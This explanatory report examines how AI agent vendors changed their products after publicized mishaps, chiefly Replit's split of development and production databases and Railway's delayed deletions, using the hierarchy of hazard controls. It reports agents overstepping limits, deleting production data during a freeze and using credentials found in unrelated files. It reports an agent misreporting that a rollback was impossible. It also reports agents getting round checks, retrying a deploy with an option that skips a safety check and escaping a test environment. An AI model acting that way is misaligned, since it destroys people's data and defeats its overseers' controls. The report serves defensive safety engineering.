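# How vendors changed AI agent products after publicized mishaps

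## What agents can damage and how vendors respond

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, calling online services or operating a web browser. Its output takes effect directly, without a person having to act on it as they would on a chatbot's answer. Since early 2025, agents have deleted company databases, wiped a folder of personal photographs and sent a large sum to a stranger. When these mishaps became news, vendors often changed their products, such as which database an agent works on or how long a deletion can be undone. Some of these changes remove the cause of the mishap, while others block only the sequence of events that was reported. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how agents work and who supplies their parts.

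### From a line of text to a lost database

The model in an agent only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. In each round, the harness sends the model the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness checks the reply against its permission rules, runs the command and adds the result to the record before starting the next round. An agent can do harm in a few rounds. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported mishaps offline and ran current models on them. The median session lasted 3 to 12 rounds, depending on the model.

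What an agent can damage depends on its tools and credentials. A coding agent's most powerful tool is usually the shell, the program that runs typed commands on the operating system. For example, `rm -r photos` deletes the folder "photos" and everything in it, without moving anything to a recycle bin. Online services require a credential, often an API token, which is a secret string that lets anyone who has it take the actions the token permits. A single request with the right token can delete a company's storage at a hosting provider, and the provider sees a valid token whether the request came from a person, a script or an agent.

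Software companies try to keep risky work away from real customers by running several copies of a system. Development is the copy where programmers try things out, such as a web shop running on a laptop with invented customers. Staging is the copy where they test changes before release, such as a new checkout page with fake orders. Production is the live system and data that real users depend on, including the shop's actual orders. Keeping these copies separate depends on credentials that limit access to each one. An agent working on a task in staging can destroy production data along the way if its access token also works in production.

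Some hazardous actions look like routine work. One example is a migration, a scripted change to a database's structure. Adding a "currency" column to an orders table does little harm, but removing a column deletes every value in it. Replit, whose product lets people build apps by chatting with an agent, warns in its documentation that certain changes to a production database need planning to avoid downtime or data loss.

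Engineers use the term blast radius for everything that one action or one credential could damage. A token that can read a single table has a small blast radius, while one that can delete any storage volume in the account could damage the whole company. Agents can often damage more than their task involves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, found that 42% of them caused harm outside the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files, or passwords and keys. Deletions made up 39% of the operations and writes 44%. Writes can also destroy data, for example by replacing a file's contents with placeholder text.

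The speed at which agents can do damage comes as much from the interfaces as from the model. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that when an authenticated program calls an operation through its API, the operation runs. Deployment scripts rely on that. Such calls have no confirmation step, presumably because programmers were expected to decide what they wanted when writing the script. An agent writes the script and runs it immediately. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, recount how an agent at the online course provider DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes cloud infrastructure, using an outdated record of what existed. The command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots.

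Agents also don't reliably flag a danger before causing harm. Wang and colleagues reviewed 164 harmful sessions of two models. In 64 of them, a tool's output had shown the hazard before the harm occurred, but the agent's own text never identified it as a hazard before the agent acted.

### The record since 2025

The same team collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept the 199 in which a verified action by the agent caused the harm. Most of the 199 were researchers' demonstrations, vendors' own tests or descriptions of attack campaigns. In 72 cases somebody outside a test suffered real harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common result (32 of 72). The two leading causes were a wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder (23 cases), and unchecked authority (21 cases). In cases of unchecked authority, the agent did roughly what it was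 asked but took a drastic step that a human process would have held for approval.

Other collections also record a good deal of damage that no attacker caused. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 547 failures of coding assistants drawn from public bug reports. Of these, 31% involved data loss, and Hasan and Biswas rated nearly 60% high or critical. People seldom file a report about a session that went well, so these percentages don't show how often the assistants fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events, including 92 safety failures without an adversary. Kumar and colleagues warn that such a catalogue cannot yield failure rates, because nobody knows how many agent runs the events came from.

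The best-known cases, most of which appear in Wang and colleagues' catalogue or its references, run as follows.

- First half of 2025: a support bot at Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reportedly invented a login policy, and customers cancelled their subscriptions.
- July 2025: Replit's agent deleted a customer's production database during a declared freeze on changes.
- Late 2025: Amazon's cloud service suffered an outage that press reports blamed on the company's coding agent Kiro.
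- Early 2026: Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, deleted a folder of photographs while tidying a desktop.
- Early 2026: an assistant running on OpenClaw lost the instruction to suggest deletions only, and deleted more than 200 emails.
- February 2026: an agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database.
- February 2026: an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet sent about $441,000 in tokens to a stranger who had posted a sad story.
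- 24 April 2026: a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software supplier to car rental firms, along with its backups, in nine seconds, as Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports.
- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models; Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches from their own tests within about two weeks, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).
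- September 2026: Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted some 48,000 working files, by the account of one developer whose Reddit post has since disappeared, which InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) relays.
- October 2026: headlines blamed an agent for the loss of a finished season of a Swedish reality show.
- November 2026: Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which came back through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

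The story that an AI agent deleted a Swedish reality series was probably wrong. The broadcaster, TV4, denied that an agent had deleted anything (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). Smaller errors are common. When Wang and colleagues checked their 253 records against the most detailed source available, they corrected 76, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name, and found 2 that the sources contradicted. Vendors may therefore change their products in response to incidents that didn't happen as reported.

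### Three kinds of vendor

The word "vendor" covers three roles here. A model maker, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the language model. An agent maker, such as Cursor, builds the harness and sets its permission rules. An infrastructure provider, such as Railway or Amazon, runs the servers, storage and databases the agent acts on. Some companies fill more than one role. Anthropic also sells its own harness, Claude Code, and Replit both supplies the agent and hosts its customers' databases.

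In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated the commands, Cursor's product ran them, and Railway's API carried out the deletion. PocketOS, the customer, also contributed, since the agent used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. In a post on X that Aquino quotes, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane wrote that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, and complained that the API had no confirmation step or separation between environments.

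Each vendor can fix a different part of the system. The model maker can train the model to be more cautious, which helps in every product that uses it but doesn't guarantee caution in any given session. The agent's maker can protect its own users by setting the harness to require approval for an action or block it. The infrastructure provider can delay or reject a deletion, whether an agent or a person requests it.

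Some evidence suggests that an agent's surroundings matter more than the choice of model. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variance in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models explained 2%. This does not show that training is useless, because the five models were all fairly recent. On a subset of the same tests, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions, against 15% to 35% for the others. Kaya and colleagues observe that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions, instructions failed to stop the agent in all three cases, and a layer beyond the agent's reach saved the data. However, three famous cases are a small sample, and the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS data was recovered from copies that the infrastructure provider held internally, which a customer could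 not have planned on.

### What a vendor does afterwards

The easiest response is an apology or a refund. Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the July 2025 deletion "Unacceptable". Such responses may matter to the customer, but they don't change the product. Documentation does a little more. Replit now gives users three checks for whether a published app uses its production database, which will help those who read the page and run the checks.

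A vendor can also add an optional feature. Masad promised a planning mode in which users could discuss a project with the agent without risk to their code, but this protects only the sessions in which someone switches it on. A changed default also protects users who take no action. Railway made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, including for customers who don't know about the PocketOS incident. An architectural change alters what the agent can reach. If development work has its own database, a bad command in development destroys only development data. These categories overlap, since Replit introduced its separate development database as a default, initially in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Safety engineers rank such measures using the hierarchy of hazard controls, which puts removing the hazard at the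 top and relying on people's care at the bottom.

Some vendors deny fault. Amazon attributed the outage of late 2025 to "misconfigured access controls" and published a rebuttal of the reports about Kiro, both of which Wang and colleagues cite. Amazon's account and the reports may conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can only delete what the access controls let it delete. Other vendors publish nothing, which is the hardest response to interpret because they may have changed nothing or may have shipped a fix without comment.

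### Whether the mishap caused the change

A change that follows a mishap may have already been under way. Replit (2025) announced previews of earlier project states and a "time travel" feature in May 2025, two months before its agent deleted the database, so the deletion did not prompt those recovery tools.

Public evidence that a mishap led to a product change comes in three grades. The evidence is strongest when the vendor names the incident. Railway (2026) stated in its 1 May release notes that it had shipped the 48-hour delay after seeing an agent delete a production database with a token from a developer's machine. In the middle grade, the change comes within days and fits the mishap, but the vendor draws no connection. Replit's separation of databases would belong here on timing alone, but Masad's post about the deletion listed it among the new safeguards, so it belongs in the strongest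 grade. In the weakest grade, the change merely came later. Replit moved its development databases onto its own infrastructure on 4 December 2025. The move affects the part of the product that failed in July, but the timing alone does not show that the failure prompted it.

Even when a vendor links a change to a named incident, the incident may not fully explain the change. Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects, already had a 48-hour window for undoing deletions; only the API lacked one. The company knew of this gap before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked for help with a volume that had vanished on 13 April 2026, eleven days before that deletion, and an employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS story spread, another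 customer, sungkhum, asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would change anything, and learned that a two-day grace period was in place and that grace periods for deleting volumes had existed before. Railway had changed the API's behaviour for everyone within a week of the PocketOS deletion, so the incident most plausibly made an existing idea urgent. Vendors also have reasons to mention a famous incident (it makes planned work look responsive) or to leave it out (a mention can read as an admission).

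## Judging a fix by the hierarchy of hazard controls

A vendor can change its product because of a mishap and still protect its users poorly. The hierarchy of hazard controls, a tool from occupational safety, offers a way to judge a protective measure before its results are known.

### Five levels of protection

The best-known version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research institute. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the institute's own page on the subject, lists five levels in order of preference:

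1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution puts something safer in its place, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
3. Engineering controls leave the hazard where it is but keep it away from workers, with barriers or ventilation.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter an area.
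5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, protects the worker who wears it.

The first three levels rank higher because they need little from the people they protect. A respirator works only if the worker wears it correctly every time, whereas a ventilation system runs all day without workers having to do anything. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, reported in 1985 that, by one estimate, hearing protectors reduced noise only about a third as much in real workplaces as in the laboratory. Engineering controls can also fail, as when a fan stops, but maintenance can make that rare.

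The ranking grew out of practitioners' experience with dust and fumes. The same agency quotes the commentary on a 1938 American standard, which advised granite cutters' employers to remove the dust with an exhaust system rather than rely on masks. A 1969 standard made this the primary objective "as far as feasible", and the new federal safety regulator adopted that paragraph word for word in 1971. In the regulator's later proceedings, nearly every safety professional endorsed the ranking, but many said it didn't apply to their own workplace.

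According to CDC, removing or replacing a hazard is easiest while people are still designing a process and hardest once the process is running. A vendor responding to a mishap is always changing a product that is already running. Substitutes can also introduce new hazards. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, replaced petroleum naphtha because it was considered safer, but it turned out to be toxic.

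### Stronger and weaker corrective actions

Hospitals use a variant that ranks the actions an organisation takes after something has gone wrong, which is closer to a vendor's situation. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed this action hierarchy in 2001 from NIOSH's model, and the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to investigating medical incidents, recommends it. Stronger actions include tubing that fits only the correct connector. Intermediate actions include checklists, extra staff and software changes such as alerts for drug interactions. Weaker actions include warnings, new policies and ordinary training. *RCA2* recommends at least one stronger or intermediate action per investigation, because weaker ones are often necessary but seldom enough alone.

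The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) applies the scheme to a patient who slid off a chair in the shower. The stronger action is to use a shower chair with straps, the intermediate one is to identify patients likely to fall and give them more help, and the weaker one is to retrain the nurses.

The guide rates having two nurses calculate a dose independently as intermediate in strength, and having one person check another's calculation as weaker. It doesn't explain why, but presumably a reviewer who has seen the first answer tends to accept it. A user who approves an agent's command is in the same position.

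### Translating the levels to agents

In a factory, the hazard threatens the worker, whereas an AI agent usually endangers somebody's data. The agent is the source of the danger and also has to follow the safety rules, so a high-ranking measure for agents should work without depending on the user's care or the model's judgment.

Elimination means the agent cannot reach production, because its working environment contains no production credentials. Substitution gives the agent a copy of the live system to work on, such as a separate development database. Engineering controls include the sandbox, in which the operating system blocks forbidden operations whatever command the model writes, and soft delete, which makes a deletion final only after a waiting period. Permission prompts, written rules and user training are administrative controls.

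Training a model to be more cautious is harder to classify. It fits better under administrative controls than substitution, because the protection still depends on the model's judgment in each session, though one could say a safer model has replaced a riskier one. Protective equipment has no close counterpart. The nearest is a backup that the customer keeps with another company, which helps only if it is recent and can be restored.

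### Prevention and recovery

Rollback fits none of the five levels because it begins after the harm. Two influential older lists, by Johnson (1975) and Haddon (1980), end with repair and rehabilitation, which could include it. In *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, Jensen compares them with an American standard that omits this step. Jensen restores it, arguing that risk includes the severity of harm as well as its probability, but gives it the lowest priority, alongside training and protective equipment.

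That low rank suits injuries, which may never heal completely, but a lost database can be restored exactly as it was at the last snapshot. It therefore makes sense to judge an agent product separately on prevention (how well it keeps an action from doing damage) and recovery (how much of the damage someone can undo), since a product can do well on one and badly on the other.

Even a good snapshot lacks the orders placed since it was taken, and customers can't use the service until somebody restores it. A rollback also can't recall a leaked password or a payment to a stranger. More than half of the cases of real harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued resulted in something other than data loss, and rollback would have helped less in many of those. Rollback fails, too, when one action destroys both the data and the backup, as happened at PocketOS.

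Soft delete is on the border between the two. It fits the entry "provide for slow release of energy" in Johnson's list. The provider still holds the data during the waiting period, so the loss hasn't happened yet. That is the reason to count it as an engineering control, but it protects only customers who notice the deletion in time.

### Which cause did the fix remove?

The proximate cause of a mishap is the event that directly produced the harm, such as a delete command. A root cause is an underlying condition that made that event possible and could make others possible. Embrey and Henderson (2004), in *Addressing the Problems of Root Cause Analysis*, describe root cause analysis as a search for both direct and underlying causes. Blocking one delete command deals with the proximate cause, but if the agent still has a credential that works in production, a different command may cause the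 next mishap.

The agent's own conduct also needs explaining. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager behaviour:** the agent is pursuing the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes:** the agent misjudges the blast radius, for example by treating a shared resource as a test one.
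- **Prompt injection:** instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, web page or tool output redirect the agent.
- **A misaligned model:** the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, before the July 2026 breaches from laboratory tests, that it did not see this in practice.

Measures high in the hierarchy work regardless of why an agent would cause harm, an advantage the workplace literature had no reason to discuss. An agent that cannot reach any production credentials cannot damage production for any of the four reasons. A rule such as "Never delete production data" may restrain an overeager agent, but it does not stop one that mistakes production data for test data, because that agent has no reason to apply it. An injected instruction may override the rule, and a misaligned model may disregard it.

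### An invented example

Suppose a small web shop keeps its staging and production copies in one account at a hosting company, and a developer once attached both to a single storage volume called "shop-staging" to save money. Months later, a colleague asks an agent to repair a failing checkout test in staging. The agent finds that the disk is full, so it uses an API token it found in a configuration file to delete the volume and create an empty one. The test now passes, but deleting the volume also erased the shop's real orders.

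The immediate cause was the delete request. The underlying causes were the shared volume, its misleading name, a powerful token in a readable file, and an API that deletes immediately. The agent was overeager in using the token, and it made an honest mistake in taking the volume for a staging one. The table ranks five possible fixes.

| Fix | Level | Other incidents it would stop | What it leaves open |
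|---|---|---|---|
| Staging gets its own volume with invented orders, and the agent's machine holds no route or credential to production | Elimination | Destructive migrations, overwritten files and leaks of customer records by an agent working in staging | A faulty change that passes its tests and that a person then releases to production |
| Staging gets a nightly copy of the production volume, but the token stays where it is | Substitution | Damage to live data through staging's own connection | The token still works on production, and the copy contains real customers' details |
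| The hosting company keeps every deleted volume for seven days | Engineering | Permanent loss of a volume that any agent, script or person deletes by mistake, if someone notices in time | Files deleted or overwritten inside a volume, and an outage until someone restores it |
| The harness asks the user before it deletes a volume | Administrative | Deletions that the user recognises as wrong | Deletions that look right, and deletions by a route the harness doesn't recognise |
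| The project's instructions forbid deleting production data | Administrative | Some overeager deletions of data that the agent has identified as production | Honest mistakes, prompt injection and misaligned models |

Either of the first two fixes would probably have saved the orders, although the nightly copy would have done so only because the agent deleted staging's volume and not the other one, which its token also allowed it to delete. The permission prompt would have shown the name "shop-staging", so a user who didn't know about the sharing would have had good reason to approve. The written rule would probably have made no difference.

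The seven-day delay ranks third in the hierarchy but protects the most customers. It covers everyone who uses the hosting company, while separate volumes protect only one shop. A vendor deciding what to build first could reasonably choose a fix that protects more customers over one that ranks higher.

### Is there such a thing as the root cause?

Many safety researchers object to the term "root cause analysis." In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) describe eight problems with the method as hospitals use it, starting with a name that implies a single cause. In one case they describe, a surgical team implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation. Investigators blamed the presence of two lenses in the room and a failed double check. They planned a new protocol, training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another surgeon at the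 same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

In Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents*, Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker, professors who study system safety, argue that believing in a root cause gives an illusion of control. If a company replaces a badly designed valve but doesn't change the review process that let the design through, the same process can later lead to a different accident. They call this "whack-a-mole". They want investigators to ask what happened, then who and how, and finally why, including the role of cost pressure and flaws in the design process. A presentation published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, adds that the choice of a root cause is arbitrary because an investigator can pick any event in the chain.

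Peerally and colleagues also describe a "problem of many hands". Equipment suppliers contribute to accidents in hospitals, but a hospital can't make them change their products, so investigators assign all the remedies to the hospital. Mishaps with agents have the same problem. The shop in the example can move its token, but only the hosting company can delay deletions.

The National Patient Safety Foundation agrees that the term is misleading and kept it only because hospitals were so used to it. These criticisms count against looking for a single cause, but we can still ask the more useful question of which contributing conditions a fix removes and which other mishaps depended on them. In the shop's case, a delay on deletions removes one condition and separate volumes remove another. Leveson and Dekker's last question is harder to answer from outside, because a customer can see that an API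 now delays deletions but usually can't see why the company once approved an API that didn't.

### Does the ranking carry over to software?

The ranking was developed for physical hazards, and there is reason to doubt that it works well for other kinds. The closest test comes from medicine, where Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 safety measures planned by four British hospital teams. By NIOSH's levels, 35 were administrative controls, 6 were engineering controls and 1 was a substitution. This could mean that the teams were poor at designing safety measures or that the ranking suits hospitals badly, and Liberati and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They object that one label such as "training" covers both a lecture and a realistic simulation, that the ranking ignores how well a measure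 fits its hazard, and that it leaves out the organisational support that any measure needs.

Fit matters for agents too. A filter that blocks one exact spelling of a delete command works automatically, as an engineering control should, but an agent can send the same request another way. A prompt that reads "this volume also serves production" would have helped the shop more than such a filter, even though it is only an administrative control.

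Unlike factory machinery, an agent may look for a way around a safety control because it treats the obstacle as part of the task. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another case, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. This behavior weakens any control that leaves another route open and strengthens the case for elimination, because an agent can't find a credential that isn't there.

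Defenders of the ranking can cite *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024), which calls NIOSH's five levels one version of a flexible idea that users can adapt to their own hazards. The central argument, that a measure that needs nobody's attention can't fail through inattention, doesn't depend on physics. The ranking has also always allowed for jobs in which the hazard has to stay. Someone must release software to production, and an agent that does this job needs a credential that works there. A narrow credential and a well-designed prompt may then be the best protection available.

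The ranking has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* (2022) notes that the hierarchy has attracted little scientific interest, although several countries' safety institutes recommend it. A fix's level is therefore best treated as a first estimate of how well it works. The RCA2 guide separates process measures, which confirm that an organisation carried out an action, from outcome measures, which show whether the action worked. A vendor's release note is at most a process measure. An outcome measure would be how often agents destroy production data before and after the change, but public incident catalogues can't provide those rates.

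## Separating development and production databases

After its agent deleted a customer's live data in July 2025, Replit gave new apps separate development and production databases and let the agent change only the development one. This separation ranks high in the hierarchy of hazard controls, but it covers only the commands the agent runs itself, and many older apps got it late.

### The deletion and Replit's promises

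The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. He was "vibe coding" an app for it, which means describing the app to an agent and leaving the programming to it. After nine days, according to SaaStr's published account, the agent deleted a database holding 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data himself, Fortune reported. SaaStr concedes that its team had never imagined there was only one database.

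The Stack, a technology news site, was less sympathetic, calling "production" a rather grand term for a quickly built pet project and pointing out that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts. Both points are fair, but the design flaw put any customer with a real business on the platform at the same risk. Replit's announcement of the fix, which the aggregator PulseAugur reproduces in part, acknowledges that Replit apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data.

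Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X on 20 July, two days after Lemkin's complaint there. The Stack, NDTV and Analytics India Magazine between them report these promises:

- **Separate databases.** Masad said that automatic separation of development and production would prevent such a deletion "categorically". Replit released it the next day as a beta for new apps, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), part of a site that condenses company blogs.
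- **Staging environments.** These were "in the works". The nearest thing Replit offers today is a temporary copy of the live app on which users can test a change.
- **One-click restore.** Masad was describing something Replit already had.
- **Documentation for the agent.** The agent would have to consult Replit's own manuals, which would help it give correct advice about recovery. Replit listed this access in its release notes of 1 August 2025.
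- **A planning mode.** Replit later announced one under the name Plan Mode, as PulseAugur records.
- **A refund and a postmortem.** A postmortem is an investigation of what went wrong. Replit discussed the Lemkin case in a post on 29 July, but Plushcap's summary of that post covers new features and gives no findings about the cause.

### From one database to two

An app finds its database through a connection string, a line of text containing the database's address, a user name and a password. Replit stores the string in an environment variable (a named setting that a program reads when it runs) called `DATABASE_URL`. Because the code refers only to that name, the same code can use one database during development and another in the live app.

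Before July 2025, Replit didn't use that possibility. The sequence went roughly like this:

1. The user asked for an app that stores data, and Replit set up one database for it.
2. In the workspace, where the agent works, `DATABASE_URL` pointed to that database.
3. When the user published the app, the live version connected to the same database, so real customers' records went into tables that the agent was still rearranging.
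4. A delete command in the workspace therefore destroyed live data immediately.

The present arrangement, which Replit explains in Replit's *Development and production databases*, differs from the second step on:

1. Replit creates a development database with every app.
2. When the user publishes, Replit creates a production database, provided that the development database contains data.
3. The published app receives its own value of `DATABASE_URL`, which points to production. The workspace, its shell and the agent's sessions keep the value that points to development.
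4. A delete command from the agent destroys test records, and the live app carries on.

In the hierarchy of controls, using a development database counts as substitution, and withholding write access to production counts as elimination. Both therefore work regardless of why the agent runs a command.

The agent can still read live data through a read replica, a copy of the production database that Replit keeps up to date and that accepts no changes. This helps when something goes wrong only in the live app, for example when one customer's order has an empty address field that no test record has. But read access can also expose confidential data. To check which database an app uses, Replit suggests asking the agent to show the five newest rows of the app's main production table, which in a shop might be real customers' records. The read-only copy protects those records from deletion but doesn't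 stop an agent from repeating them somewhere it shouldn't.

The first version also required more work from users than the present one. According to Digital Watch, an app in the July beta began with an empty production database, and developers had to transfer changes to it by hand. Replit said it would migrate existing apps automatically, but that took time. In a thread on Replit's forum, *Development Database?*, a user reported that the database pane now read "Development Database" although the database held live data from real users, and that they could not find a production database. Another user explained that the label had changed ahead of the migration. For those apps, the new label may briefly have increased the risk to live data, since a person or an agent who trusted the label would have had reason to treat the data as disposable.

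On 5 December 2025, four and a half months after Masad's post, Replit announced in its release notes that its new database was generally available and the default for all new apps.

### How a change reaches production

Once an app has two databases, their structures drift apart. If the agent adds a "delivery date" column in development and writes code that uses it, the code will fail in production until the column is added there too. Someone has to migrate the change to production, and on Replit that person may have no training. In a post of 9 December 2025, Replit described the difficulty as serving a user who may not know "what a database migration even is".

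Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* describes how Replit applies development database changes to production. The user and the agent change the development database as they like, and Replit keeps no running list of the changes. At publishing, drizzle-kit compares the structures of the two databases and generates the commands that would make production match development. Replit chose a deterministic method, so the same two structures always yield the same commands. The agent doesn't write the commands, so it can't improvise destructive ones at that point.

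Publishing an update that alters the database now involves these steps:

1. The user selects Publish, and Replit works out the differences.
2. The Publish pane flags any change that could remove data, such as dropping a column that still has values in it.
3. Replit tries the commands on a temporary copy of the production database.
4. If the user wants, Replit also starts a preview, in which the new version of the app runs on the migrated copy.
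5. The user approves, and Replit applies the commands to production, sometimes stopping the app briefly.

The trial on a copy catches errors that may not appear in the development database, before the migration runs in production. Suppose the agent changes a "quantity" column from text to numbers. The change succeeds in development, where the table holds a dozen invented orders, but fails on the production data because one customer typed "two boxes". Replit's documentation lists other changes that need similar care, including adding a required field with no default value and requiring every entry to be unique when the table already contains duplicates.

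Renames are more dangerous because they can lose data without causing an error. If the agent renames a customer table's "phone" column to "phone_number" in development, a comparison of the development and production structures shows one missing column and one new column, just as it would if the agent had deleted the phone numbers and added an unrelated field. Replit therefore asks the user whether the change is a rename, and warns that the migration will drop the data unless the user confirms that it is.

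This problem also occurs without agents. PlanetScale, which hosts databases for software developers, added a similar warning for changes that would drop a column or table. Coutermarsh writes in *Deploy requests now alert on potential unwanted changes* that a rename inspired it. PlanetScale also lets a developer reverse a structural change in production with one click while keeping the data written in the meantime. Replit's remedy for production is to return the database to an earlier point in time, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. A shop that noticed its missing phone numbers a day later would get them back, but it would lose that day's orders unless somebody saved them separately. PlanetScale's design therefore looks better for recovering from a bad migration.

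The approval is probably the weakest part of Replit's flow. In the hierarchy, it is an administrative control, and it depends on the decision of a user who may not know what a migration is. The preview would help such a user most, because it replaces a list of database commands with an app they can click through, but it is optional.

Even experienced users can find the choice unclear. In the forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who could write their own migration scripts had 84 tables in development and 71 in production, and wanted to keep the two databases different. They had turned on a setting to ignore database migrations, but a dialog about conflicts still appeared, and they asked Replit whether clicking "Submit" would alter the production database. Users should not have to guess about that, especially since most of Replit's customers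 know less than this user did.

The comparison also leaves out functions and triggers, which are small programs stored in the database. Replit states that publishing carries across tables, columns, indexes and several other kinds of structure, but not these. If the agent builds a trigger that records every price change, it will work in development but be missing from the live app. This is more likely to cause a puzzling bug than a loss of data, although an app could depend on a trigger to keep its records consistent.

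### What can still reach live data

Replit states flatly that its agent cannot modify the production database. This seems true of the commands the agent runs itself, but the agent could still change the database indirectly in several ways.

Approved migrations are the most obvious way for an agent's changes in development to reach production. Deleting rows in development doesn't affect production, because publishing doesn't carry ordinary data across. If the agent deletes a table or column, however, the next publish will propose deleting it in production too. If Replit's agent repeated the July mishap today by removing whole tables, Lemkin would still have his live records, but he would later see a warning that publishing could remove them. The separation is a large improvement for users who read that warning, because the deletion no longer takes effect in production immediately.

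An agent can also damage production data through the app's own code, which is a less visible route. The agent writes that code, which has full access to the production database once the app is published. For example, the agent might add a nightly job to remove inactive accounts, but the job counts everyone who hasn't changed their password in a year as inactive. The two databases have identical structures, so the comparison at publishing finds no differences. The job then uses a valid credential to delete real customers' accounts. Code can change the database's structure too. The forum user with 84 tables had a start-up script that applied its own migrations whenever the live app launched. Separating the databases can't prevent this kind of damage, because an app must be able to write to its own database to be useful. Testing the code before release, including jobs that run only at night,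 might help.

Users can also edit production records by hand after turning on an editing switch. When publishing, they can choose to copy development data into the production database, which Replit warns will overwrite the data already there. They can also connect a database from another company, such as Supabase, by storing its connection string in Secrets, where Replit keeps an app's passwords and keys. Replit's database tool shows only the databases that Replit manages. If an outside database holds live data and its connection string is in the workspace, the development environment again has access to live data, and the agent may be able to reach real records with a single command. Replit recommends prompting the agent to check Secrets "without showing any secret values", which suggests that the agent can read those values.

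Older apps had the least protection. Until December 2025, Replit hosted development databases with another company, Neon. According to Replit, users whose apps still have a Neon database create the separate production database themselves from the publishing pane, while newer apps get one automatically. Replit is moving the older databases to its own infrastructure automatically, but the upgrade runs only when somebody opens the app in the editor. A small business that published an app in early 2025 and hasn't touched it since could still have one database for everything. The agent poses no danger while the app is idle, so the upgrade matters when the owner next opens the app, perhaps to ask the agent for a small repair.

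Under Replit's old system, copying an app also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used one database. An agent experimenting on the copy could damage the original's live data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after the Lemkin deletion. Its guide for affected owners covers apps copied from an app that had a database before 9 January 2026.

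The upgrade also saved each app's old connection string among the Secrets as `NEON_DATABASE_URL`, "for reference". The guide tells owners to compare that string in the original app with the one the published copy uses. If they match, the copy is still running on the original's old database. So until the shutdown, an upgraded app's workspace could contain a working credential for another app's live data. PocketOS lost its database to an agent that had found this kind of credential.

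Replit was right to stop sharing one database between development and production, but the change carried its own risk. Replit warned owners to move before the deadline or face downtime and possibly permanent data loss. Moving meant exporting a database, importing it elsewhere and overwriting production with the result. This is one of the riskier operations in database work, and even customers who had never had a problem with the shared database had to do it.

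### Did the deletion prompt the separation?

Masad's post is strong evidence that the deletion prompted the separation, but the dates suggest that some of the work had begun earlier. Lemkin complained on Friday 18 July, Masad wrote on Sunday that the team had worked around the weekend, and the beta opened on Monday. A team could finish a new database arrangement in a weekend, but it probably couldn't design and build one that fast for a platform of Replit's size.

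Evidence from May supports the suspicion. Plushcap's index of Replit's blog lists a 1,780-word post called "Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding", dated 15 May 2025. In its summary of a Replit post of the same length, Plushcap reports that the company "is introducing dev/prod separation for databases", alongside a security scanner and App History, a feature for returning to earlier versions of an app. The post was online by 21 May, when Soto (2025) linked to it in *Replit App History* on Neon's blog.

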